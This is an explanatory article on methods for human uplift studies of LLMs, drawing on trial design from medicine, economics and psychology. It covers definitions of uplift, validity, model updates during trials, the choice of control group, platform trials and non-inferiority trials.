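# Measuring how much LLMs help people: methods from medicine, economics and psychology, and their limits

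## What an uplift study measures and where its methods come from

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Most of these studies test systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually recruit a group of people, randomly choose who may use the system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. This design is called a randomized controlled trial (RCT), and researchers in medicine, economics and psychology had used it for decades before anyone applied it to chatbots.

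Some uplift studies look for benefits, such as faster programming or better legal work. Others test whether a chatbot would help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers have written safety policies that make a model's release depend partly on whether it would give such help. Testing the model alone on a fixed set of questions (a benchmark) is not enough to measure the benefits or the dangers, because both also depend on the user's skill in rephrasing requests and catching bad advice.

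### One word, several meanings

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison. It can be zero or negative. Not everybody uses the word this way, and the differences matter when comparing different organisations' figures.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "uplift" most broadly. Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared several definitions in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They read RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025; "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI) as covering any increase in human performance from AI access. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later RAND-led team, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), counted any change in performance, whether an increase or a decrease, relative to what would have happened without the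 AI (the counterfactual). They call "uplift" a misnomer because some uplift studies find no improvement.

The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) at first had a narrower aim for its human uplift evaluations, which was to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search. A trial of AI in customer service is not an uplift study under that definition. The institute also noted that LLMs are often wrong and may leave a novice worse off. Since renamed the AI Security Institute, it has also run a trial of ordinary work tasks with 500 participants, which it describes as measuring "productivity gains".

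At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a single document contains at least four usages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, describes:

- a panel of more than a dozen experts who rated the model's "uplift" from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert), with a median of 2;
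- a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a virology protocol, 12 of them with the new model and 6 with only the internet;
- an "uplift trial" in which all ten participants had the model, with no control group mentioned, and graders judged how much it had helped;
- a staff survey on "productivity uplift" relative to no AI at all, with a geometric mean of about 4×.

Only the virology trial compares people who had the AI with people who didn't. The expert ratings are judgements about the model, and the survey figure is what employees believe about themselves. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses what "productivity uplift" means in that survey. On one straightforward reading, a 4× uplift means the company would be equally well off without the AI if its technical staff could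 fit four hours of work into every hour. An employee who answers "4×" may mean something much weaker, such as finishing certain tasks in a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used "uplift" to mean a difference between randomized groups. The researchers recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. With GPT-4, mean accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues say that OpenAI rarely uses the term and means by it a change in performance from one model version to the next, but in this study it plainly refers to people. OpenAI's later safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a related idea under another name.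 One of its thresholds is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known biological or chemical threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The 2024 experiment used a different baseline, the internet as it was at the time.

Even when researchers agree on what to measure, they report it on different scales. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists results from studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, some as differences in mean scores and others as ratios, such as 2.53× for Claude Opus 4. Converting one into the other requires the control group's score. A rise from 2% to 5% and a rise from 30% to 75% are both 2.5×, but the first is a difference of 3 percentage points and the second is 45.

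Definitions of uplift have converged somewhat. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), describes participants who attempt difficult tasks with and without AI assistance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, asks whether AI meaningfully enhances a user's ability to carry out tasks relative to a "status quo". Neither limits the term to criminals. But a general definition leaves much unspecified, and one team that designed a laboratory study concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that uplift "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize". The team's solution was to first write down who the imagined user is, what they want and what resources they have. That description should then determine which outcome to measure.

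### Two outcomes, one of them invisible

In a hypothetical trial, 200 junior analysts attempt the same task. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to a treatment group, which uses an LLM assistant, and the other 100 to a control group, which works without it. Graders mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. In the treatment group 52 analysts pass, and in the control group 40 do.

These numbers are meant to estimate how much the assistant changes analysts' results. In the potential outcomes framework, which underlies RCTs in medicine, economics and psychology, each analyst has two outcomes: Y(1), the result with the assistant, and Y(0), the result without it. The assistant's effect on one analyst is Y(1) − Y(0). If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, this effect is 1 for someone who would pass only with the assistant, −1 for someone who would pass only without it, and 0 for someone whose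 result would be the same either way.

Nobody ever sees both numbers for the same person at the same moment. An analyst who had the assistant and passed might have passed without it. Individual effects therefore stay hidden, but the average does not need them one by one, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

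The treatment group reveals Y(1) for 100 analysts and the control group reveals Y(0) for the other 100. What remains is to make each group stand for all 200, and this is what randomization does. Suppose instead that the analysts had chosen for themselves. Half volunteer for the assistant, and the volunteers are the keener half: 48% of them would pass unaided, against 32% of the others. If the assistant adds 12 percentage points for everybody, 60% of the volunteers pass and 32% of the rest. The gap is 28 points, of which 12 come from the assistant and 16 from who volunteered. In symbols:

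gap between users and non-users = average effect on users + (average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users)

Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average. The two groups tend to have similar proportions of motivated analysts, experienced analysts and analysts who slept badly, and to be similar in traits that nobody recorded. Chance can still produce an uneven split in any one trial, so the result needs a margin of error.

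The estimate for the invented trial is 52% − 40% = 12 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −2 to +26 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The data are consistent with an assistant that has no effect or slightly lowers the pass rate, and also with one that raises it by about 25 percentage points.

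An average gain of 12 points also doesn't identify who benefited. Even if the two pass rates are exact, the assistant could have moved 12% of the analysts from fail to pass and harmed no one, or moved 52% from fail to pass and 40% from pass to fail. The truth is probably much nearer the first case, but the trial alone cannot show that, because the two groups contain different people.

A study's estimand is the exact effect it sets out to estimate, defined by the people, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the period. In the invented trial, it is the effect of having this assistant, rather than working without it, on the pass rate of junior analysts like these for this task on the day of the trial. Changing any of these parts may change the size of the effect.

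### The stable-treatment assumption

A researcher who writes Y(1) and Y(0), with nothing else inside the brackets, is already making what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or the stable-treatment assumption for short. It has two parts.

The assumption of *no interference between people* is that an analyst's result does not depend on which other analysts have the assistant. Suppose someone in the treatment group finds a good way to structure the task and describes it to a colleague in the control group. The colleague's result then differs from what it would have been if nobody had the assistant, so the control group no longer measures Y(0). If we drop this assumption entirely, each analyst has a potential outcome for every way of assigning the assistant among 200 people, instead of just two.

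*No hidden versions of the treatment.* "With the assistant" must mean the same thing for everyone in the treatment group. If half the group had a model that refuses certain requests and the other half had one that answers them, Y(1) would refer to two different quantities. The average would combine the two, and a reader who didn't know this would mistake it for the effect of one product. The same problem can arise in the comparison group, where "without the assistant" could mean a search engine for one analyst and help from a senior colleague for another.

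Neither part of the assumption holds perfectly in any field. Vaccinated people protect their neighbours, and surgeons perform the same operation differently. Researchers in those fields know roughly where the assumption fails and design their studies around it. With LLMs, both parts can fail at once, because users pass on what they learn and a provider can change the system without telling anyone.

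### What each field contributed

Ronald Fisher developed random assignment for agricultural experiments in the 1920s, and medicine later made it routine in studies of people. The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, became the model. Over the following decades, medical researchers added safeguards against bias. They hide the next assignment from whoever is enrolling patients, so that nobody can choose which group a patient joins. Where possible, they keep patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. They analyse people in the group they were assigned to, even if those people never took the drug, and they register the study plan before the results come in.

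Economists took trials out of the clinic and into job centres, schools and villages, where the experimenter controls much less. People given a place on a training course may not turn up, and people denied one may find another course. Economists therefore developed methods for separating the effect of an offer from the effect of taking it up, which apply directly to office workers who receive an AI licence and ignore it. Economists now also run many trials involving AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counted entries in two registries of economics trials and found that those involving AI were on track to make up one in five, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The share of uplift studies is smaller, because the count includes image recognition and other machine learning as well as chatbots, and a trial can involve AI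 without measuring what its users can do.

A test score is useful only if it reflects an ability, and psychologists have developed a theory of when it does and methods for checking. They also developed repeated-measures designs, in which the same person works under each condition in turn. These designs need fewer participants because each person's results are compared with their own. However, people who use the assistant first may learn something from it that affects their later work without it.

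### Four kinds of validity

Psychology also supplied the usual terms for what can go wrong in a study. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell set them out in a 2002 textbook, and Kelly and colleagues built their 33 guidelines for AI trials around them. A study can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another, so asking whether it is valid is rarely useful without specifying which kind.

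Construct validity is how well the treatment, the comparison and the measures represent what the study is meant to be about. Suppose the graders in the invented trial reward long, fluent answers. The assistant easily produces such answers, so the pass rate could rise by 12 points without any change in the quality of the analysis.

Internal validity is how well the study supports the claim that the treatment caused the difference. If 20 people in the control group used a chatbot on their phones, or if the weakest people in the treatment group dropped out, the 12-point difference would no longer measure only the effect of the assistant.

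External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks, settings, systems and times. The analysts were junior and did only one task. Senior staff might gain less from the same assistant, and next year's assistant might help everyone more.

Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data can support the conclusion researchers draw from them. The invented trial is weak in this respect because it is too small. If the true effect were exactly 12 points, a trial of this size would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 270 people in each group.

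The fields do not give the four types of validity equal weight. Paskov and colleagues observe that economists kept internal and external validity but largely stopped talking about construct validity, a serious omission when the treatment is as hard to define as "AI". Paskov and colleagues left out statistical conclusion validity because the practitioners they interviewed talked about defining, identifying and generalizing effects, not estimating them.

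Researchers disagree about how much statistical proof to demand. Kelly and colleagues want a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05, along with effect sizes and intervals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried its protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, partly because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one unambiguous answer. That premise looks doubtful, because developers do set numerical thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had decided to treat its virology result as notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. Still, the objection to hypothesis testing is reasonable for small samples. The invented trial has a p-value of about 0.09, which misses both thresholds, but its interval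 extends to 26 points. A reader told only that the result was "not significant" may conclude that there was no effect, even though the upper end of the interval may be the most important number for a safety decision.

### What practitioners report

Published uplift studies often leave out what went wrong, and some studies are never published. Paskov and colleagues therefore asked the people who run them. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two members of the team independently coded every transcript for recurring themes. RAND published the results in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and the team revised the paper in May.

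The conversations covered 16 distinct studies. Nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Six were about biology, the most common subject, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. All but one were randomized trials with at least two groups. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so the invented trial is larger than most of them. If it had 110 people, split evenly, and the same pass rates, its interval would widen to about −6 to +30 points.

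The team identified nine problems from the interviews and sorted them by how much they stem from LLMs. A problem is "LLM-native" if it arises from properties specific to LLMs and earlier trials offer little or no precedent. It is "LLM-transformed" if there is precedent but the standard remedies are inadequate. It is "LLM-intensified" if the standard remedies still largely work and LLMs mainly make the problem more frequent or severe.

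| Problem | Validity mainly at risk | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system changes during the study | Construct, internal | LLM-native |
| Choosing a control condition when AI is everywhere | Construct | LLM-transformed |
| Users' unequal and changing skill with AI | Internal, external | LLM-transformed |
| Effects that spread between people, and controls who use AI anyway | Internal | LLM-transformed |
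| Expectations of users who know that they have AI | Internal, external | LLM-transformed |
| Tasks that cover only part of the real activity | Construct | LLM-intensified |
| Recruiting the people who matter | External | LLM-intensified |
| Incomplete documentation | External | LLM-intensified |
| Reading results across models and over time | External | LLM-intensified |

Only one of the nine problems is new in kind, which is good news for anyone hoping to borrow methods. But a borrowed method may look adequate and still fail on the four "transformed" problems. The team sorted the problems by its own judgement, as an aid to interpretation, and relied on a narrow group of 16 interviewees, 14 of whom worked at American institutions and only one of whom worked at an AI company. Developers run many of the most consequential uplift studies themselves, and they may have met difficulties or found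 solutions that outsiders have not.

The broader finding is that the demands on a study conflict. In realistic settings, people can share what they learn and use other tools, while tightly controlled tasks may not resemble anyone's actual work. Keeping dangerous details secret also prevents readers from judging the evidence. Rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, and the system being tested may change in that time. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs.

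## Defining the treatment when the model keeps changing

In a drug trial, patients get the same treatment on the last day as on the first. The protocol names the compound and the dose, and the manufacturer tests each batch against a specification. Medical researchers use the term "treatment fidelity" for how closely the treatment people receive matches the one in the protocol.

An LLM-based system is harder to hold still. While a study is running, the provider can change:

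- the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's responses
- the instructions that the provider places, out of sight, ahead of the user's messages
- the tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- the safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers
- the default settings and the computing infrastructure, including which model a request reaches

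Several of these can change how often the system refuses requests, and the user sees only the refusal. A treatment can also become temporarily unavailable. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, when the company brought back Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner, identified only as Expert N, who ran into this problem while designing an experiment. N's team had noticed that publicly available models could run code and install software. Then "the same exact model" began refusing far more requests, which N attributed to an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. N warned that researchers who run a three-month study without knowing about such an update are "comparing apples and oranges". Many of the other interviewees also couldn't clearly tell which version they were using.

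There is some direct evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make 5,400 investment decisions about startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year later, Facchini sent identical prompts to the same version, and the overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although no single effect passed the strictest test. The cause is unknown, and the software used in the first round did not store the version name that OpenAI's servers returned.

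Facchini also repeated the test after five weeks, which is closer to the length of an uplift trial. Of the five models that kept their names, three showed no detectable change, one (Claude Fable 5.1) clearly changed, and the evidence on the fifth was mixed. These tests measured bias in investment decisions, so they don't show how much a user's results would change.

A more dramatic case is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that found a strong effect in May 2026 and exactly zero in June. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update. But they had only eight runs in each month, and a fault in their own software could also have produced eight exact zeros.

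### One average, two versions

Suppose half the treatment group in the invented trial had an older version of the assistant, which adds 6 percentage points to the control group's 40% pass rate, and the other half had a newer version, which adds 18. Then 23 of 50 analysts pass with the older version and 29 of 50 with the newer one. In total, 52 of 100 pass, compared with 40% in the control group, so the study reports an effect of 12 points.

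The 12-point estimate is an average across the two versions and doesn't describe the effect of either one. If a developer's safety policy required extra safeguards above 15 points, relying on this average would wrongly exempt the newer version. Researchers who know which analyst had which version can compare each half with the control group, but the standard error of each estimate would be about 9 points. The 12-point gap between the versions has a standard error of about 10, so a trial of this size could easily fail to detect it.

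The effect of a model update on a study depends on how the update reaches participants. Suppose every analyst works for two weeks and the provider updates the assistant for everyone at the end of the first week. The comparison between treatment and control is still fair, but the estimand is now the effect of two weeks with an assistant that improved halfway through, which no future user will be offered.

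An update that reaches only some participants can also bias the result. Suppose instead that each analyst works for one day of their choice, and the update arrives between the first week and the second. Stronger analysts tend to book early, so 46% of the early group would pass unaided, compared with 34% of the late group. The older version adds 6 percentage points, so the early half of the treatment group passes at 46 + 6 = 52%. The newer version adds 18 points, so the late half passes at 34 + 18 = 52%. A researcher who compares the two halves will conclude that the update did nothing, even though it tripled the assistant's effect.

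Comparing treated participants with controls who worked in the same week solves this. The early half then shows a gain of 6 points and the late half a gain of 18. This works only if both groups work in both weeks and the researchers know when the update happened. Some teams schedule the two groups at different times to stop participants from sharing tips, which makes the same-week comparison impossible.

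Detecting the update can take little effort. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, repeatedly sent its models a fixed set of test prompts, known as canaries, with randomness set to a minimum. Within hours, the canaries showed that the provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the study's. A subtler change would be harder to detect. An uplift team could send its own canaries every morning through the interface that participants use and count the refusals, but it would still miss any change that affects only long conversations or requests outside the set.

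An update may not help. In the same study, scoring agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5.

### Fixing the function and letting the form vary

Health researchers often test what they call complex interventions, which are treatments that no two sites deliver identically, such as an operation or a rehabilitation programme. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) updated the British guidance on how to test them. It says researchers can standardise what a treatment does more strictly than the form it takes. They break the treatment into components and agree in advance which variations to permit and which to prohibit. In a trial of minimally invasive surgery to remove the oesophagus, for instance, surgeons agreed on the core components of the operation,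 and the trial team used photographs to check that the surgeons had followed them.

Some trials plan from the start for parts of the treatment to vary. *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention for shared care* describes a mental health trial in which every general practice got the same toolkit, payment and trained facilitators, while other parts of the programme could differ from place to place.

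At least one large uplift study fits this approach, whether or not its designers had the guidance in mind. Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the treatment group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the group also got ChatGPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The treatment's function, access to the three companies' leading models, stayed the same while its form changed twice. The result therefore applies to leading models in the summer of 2025 as a group and can't be attributed to any one of them.

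For this to work, researchers have to write down the limits beforehand. An uplift protocol might permit changes to the look of the interface and new models from the same companies, but not the loss of image reading or a refusal rate above 5% on the canaries. Health researchers often skip this step. *Intervention description is not enough*, a study of seven trials of complex interventions, found that the number, nature and length of patients' sessions varied enormously, and that nobody had specified the variation in advance.

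A deeper problem with borrowing the idea is that two chatbots can have the same function, such as answering questions about laboratory technique, and differ greatly in how often they are right. People usually want an uplift study to tell them about that difference, and a study that treats it as permitted variation in form can't do so. The 12-point average is a reasonable answer for an employer who wants to know what "an up-to-date assistant" did for staff that year, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the newer version. Researchers using this approach need developers to provide a record of which version each participant used and when it changed.

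### Agreeing on updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar difficulty, because manufacturers keep improving the software in devices that have already passed review. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the U.S. Code section *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, changes that follow an approved plan do not need a further application.

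The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of the plan: a description of the planned modifications, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

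An uplift study could copy this structure. Before the trial, the developer and the researchers would agree on a list of tolerable updates and a test for each. If an update is on the list and passes its test, the trial would continue as before. Any other update would start a new phase, which the researchers would analyse separately. SPIRIT-AI, a standard for the protocols of medical AI trials, already requires a plan for handling updates.

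A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. Under the U.S. Code, the older device in that comparison must be the version that existed before any planned changes. This rule is especially worth copying because small changes can add up. If a research team compares each update only with the one before it and tolerates a 2-point shift, ten updates could move the assistant by 20 points without ever failing the test. The team should instead compare every update with the version that started the trial.

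A device manufacturer controls its own software, but most independent researchers are customers of the company whose system they study, so they would have to negotiate a change plan with it. A developer that runs its own trial could commit to one immediately. Facchini read the terms and documentation of five model providers and one hosting platform in October 2026 and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a warning before changes. Some companies did state notice periods for retiring models, but in both cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral, the company gave three months' notice although its own policy said six.

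The other obstacle is that uplift has no quick acceptance test, because it depends on what people do with the system. Software that classifies skin lesions has a narrow job, so its maker can check an update against labelled images in an afternoon. But an updated LLM could score the same on every canary and still explain a mistake more clearly to a novice. The FDA also approves a plan for a different purpose, which is to keep a device safe and effective on the market. A trial needs results from before and after an update to measure the same effect, and FDA approval doesn't certify that.

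### Freezing the model

The more obvious solution is to keep the model fixed during the study. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to pin the model version by requesting the same dated snapshot throughout. They add that claims about any other version should require new evidence. Some practitioners in the RAND interviews want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to supply identifiers for the whole configuration as well as the model.

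Pinning a model version does not guarantee that the whole system stays the same. Four of the six companies in Facchini's survey offered pinned versions, but only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model itself would not change. That promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In an uplift study on a dangerous subject, the safety filter may matter most of these. A pinned version is still much better than a general model name, which a provider can redirect to a newer model at any time.

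Researchers can hold more of the treatment constant by building their own interface around a pinned model, which lets them control the instructions and the tools. But participants then aren't using the same product as the public, so a trial meant to describe that product loses construct validity. Running a model on the researchers' own computers would hold nearly everything constant, but it requires the weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models.

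Snapshots also expire. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was available under the same name and by the same route a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a trial that used it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, which would make later replications possible if it also let researchers use them. Freezing the model keeps updates from affecting a trial's result, but even with perfect access, many users may have moved on to another model by the time the result appears.

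### Adding and dropping arms

A platform trial adds and drops treatments, called arms, while keeping the same protocol, recruitment system and set of outcomes. The best-known example is RECOVERY, which British researchers started in March 2020 to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. A computer assigned patients to usual care or to usual care plus one of several drugs. By the end of June the researchers had stopped testing hydroxychloroquine, which did not help, and shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. They later added other treatments, including antibodies that hadn't existed when the trial began.

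In an uplift study, each model version would be a separate arm. When a provider replaces a version, the researchers would close its arm and open a new one, so they never average a version that improves scores by 6 points with one that improves them by 18. All the arms would share a control group, so the researchers would need to recruit far fewer participants.

The shared control group also creates the main risk of a misleading comparison, because usual care can change during a trial. After June 2020, dexamethasone became part of usual care for the sicker patients in RECOVERY. If the researchers had compared a drug they added in 2021 with control patients from April 2020, they would have credited the new drug with lives that dexamethasone saved. Statisticians call the earlier patients non-concurrent controls. RECOVERY's main analyses avoided this problem by comparing each drug with control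 patients whom the computer could have assigned to that drug at the same time.

The same thing can happen with the analysts. Suppose 100 controls take part in spring and 40% pass. In autumn the researchers add a new assistant, and recruit 100 people to use it and 100 more controls. The pass rate is 58% for the new users and 48% for the autumn controls, who do better than the spring controls, perhaps because ordinary search tools have improved.

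| Controls used | Control pass rate | Apparent effect of the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn only | 48% | 10 points |
| Spring and autumn together | 44% | 14 points |
| Spring only | 40% | 18 points |

Only the 10-point estimate comes entirely from people randomly assigned to the two conditions. Adding the spring controls reduces the standard error from about 7 points to 6, which is too small an improvement to justify a 4-point bias.

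Statistical models can try to correct for the season by estimating its effect from arms that ran in both seasons, such as one using an older assistant. They usually assume that the season changes outcomes by the same amount in every arm, which is doubtful for LLMs. If people get better at using chatbots between spring and autumn, the pass rate rises in every arm with a chatbot but not among the controls. The safest course is to keep recruiting controls for as long as the trial runs and, in the main analysis, to compare each assistant only with controls recruited over the same period.

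A platform trial needs developers to keep each version available until its arm is full, and to announce when they replace it. For example, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. It announced this in its changelog, so a research team could have seen the change and opened a new arm. If a developer changes a model without announcing it, the same arm will include people who used different models, and the researchers won't know.

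### A trial that keeps recruiting

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, has suggested something close to a platform trial for LLMs. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti describes a "continuous" RCT that recruits new participants and observes their performance as companies release new models. The idea appears only in a single sentence in a footnote, and is meant for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. Righetti mainly proposes running a separate trial about every six months.

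The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward.

Recruiting enough people is the harder constraint. Detecting a 12-point effect with 80% power takes about 270 people in each group, as calculated in the previous section. If a continuous trial recruited 20 people a week and gave half of them the newest model, it would need 27 weeks per model. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. At that pace, each model would get about 20 users before the next came out, and the 95% interval would extend about 31 points on either side of the estimated effect.

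The researchers could test a subset of the releases, or pool neighbouring models and estimate how uplift changes over time. Pooling would show whether the danger or benefit is growing, but researchers couldn't use it to clear a particular model for release. Developers could give the researchers access before launch, which would give them a few extra weeks to test each model. Developers could do little, however, to stop the tasks from leaking. Former participants may describe them to new ones or post them online, where later models can access them. If the researchers write replacements, a change in the results may come from the new tasks instead of the new model.

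## Choosing what the AI-assisted group is compared with

The uplift that researchers measure depends on what the control group uses instead of the model, even if the developer freezes the model for the whole trial. Medical researchers usually choose one of three comparators. Comparing a drug with a placebo, an inert imitation such as a sugar pill, tests whether the drug does anything beyond what patients get from believing they are being treated. Comparing it with usual care, which is whatever patients would receive anyway, tests whether adding the drug to present practice would help. Comparing it with the best existing treatment shows whether doctors should switch, since a new painkiller may work better than a sugar pill but worse than ibuprofen.

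LLM studies have rough counterparts to placebo, usual care and the best existing treatment. Giving the control group no tools is closest to a placebo, although nobody in that group believes they have an assistant. Internet search is usual care for most office work. The best existing treatment is an older model for people who already use AI, and may be a human expert for people who have access to one. Comparison with an expert may suit an employer deciding whether junior staff should consult an LLM or a senior colleague, but it is less relevant to studies of misuse, since a would-be poisoner rarely knows a toxicologist who would help.

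Paskov and colleagues found that the studies their interviewees had worked on varied widely in what the control group could use. Some allowed only basic internet search, and others let participants consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee, Expert P, gave the example of trials of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot, so a trial can only compare it with what their editors already did, not with "no technology".

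In the invented trial, 52% of analysts with the assistant pass. Suppose the researchers had run it with five different control groups:

| What the controls have | Controls who pass | Apparent uplift | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 25% | +27 points | Does the assistant help someone who has nothing else? |
| A search engine without AI | 40% | +12 points | Does it add to the internet as it used to be? |
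| A search engine with AI summaries | 45% | +7 points | Does it add to the internet as it is? |
| Last year's assistant | 48% | +4 points | Is the upgrade worth having? |
| Help from a senior analyst | 60% | −8 points | Can it replace the expert? |

All five figures are correct, but a headline that gives one without its comparator is nearly meaningless. The practitioners in the RAND interviews want each study to name the tool or workflow that the AI replaces, and suggest standard sets of control tools for common settings such as academic research. The last row needs particular care because experts differ so much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that developers' reports sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without specifying how expert those humans were.

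### When the internet contains AI

Internet search became the default comparator in studies of dangerous uses because it seemed to represent the world before chatbots. OpenAI's 2024 biology experiment used it, and a definition that *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes gives it as the example of a "status quo" tool. But in May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results in the United States. A control participant who types a question into a search box may now read an LLM's answer without opening a chatbot or breaking any rule. (Participants who secretly use a chatbot are a separate problem.)

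In the table, AI summaries raise the control group's pass rate from 40% to 45%, so the assistant's apparent uplift falls from 12 points to 7 even though the assistant is as good as before. Someone who compared an internet-controlled study from 2023 with one from 2026 could wrongly conclude that chatbots had become less useful.

Whether researchers should remove the summaries depends on the decision they want to inform. An employer choosing software this year should compare it with search as employees now use it, including the summaries. A government that wants to know how much danger LLMs have created altogether needs a control group that doesn't use them. Researchers can block the summaries and record participants' screens to check, but they can't remove every influence of LLMs. Participants will find some web pages that LLMs wrote, and they may remember things a chatbot taught them before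 the study. An AI-free search engine is also becoming an artificial condition that few people outside a study would choose.

People may also refuse to take part in a study if the control condition is working without AI. In August 2025, METR began a study that asked experienced software developers to do some of their tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. The developers who refuse are probably those who gain most from AI, so losing them makes the estimated speed-up too small.

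### Non-inferiority trials and biocreep

Once an effective treatment exists, researchers can rarely justify giving seriously ill patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, so it doesn't have to work better, as long as it isn't much worse. The researchers decide beforehand how much worse they will accept, and this limit is called the non-inferiority margin.

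Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the new drug's cure rate is 1 point lower than the old one's. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2 points, the drug passes, because the data rule out a loss of 5 points. If the interval runs from −7 to +5, the drug fails, even though the estimate is the same. A smaller trial makes failure more likely because its interval is wider.

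The weakness appears when each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. Suppose the first drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 60%. If each later drug cures 4 percentage points fewer than the one before it and still passes its trial, the cure rates fall to 76%, 72%, 68%, 64% and 60%, and the fifth successor is no better than the placebo. Statisticians call this drift biocreep.

Biocreep is less likely than this example suggests. A trial with a 5-point margin would need about 27,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a drug that is truly 4 points worse. Smaller trials would pass it only by luck, and five such passes in a row are unlikely. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated long series of trials and found that biocreep was rare, except when the comparator's own effect changed from one trial to the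 next.

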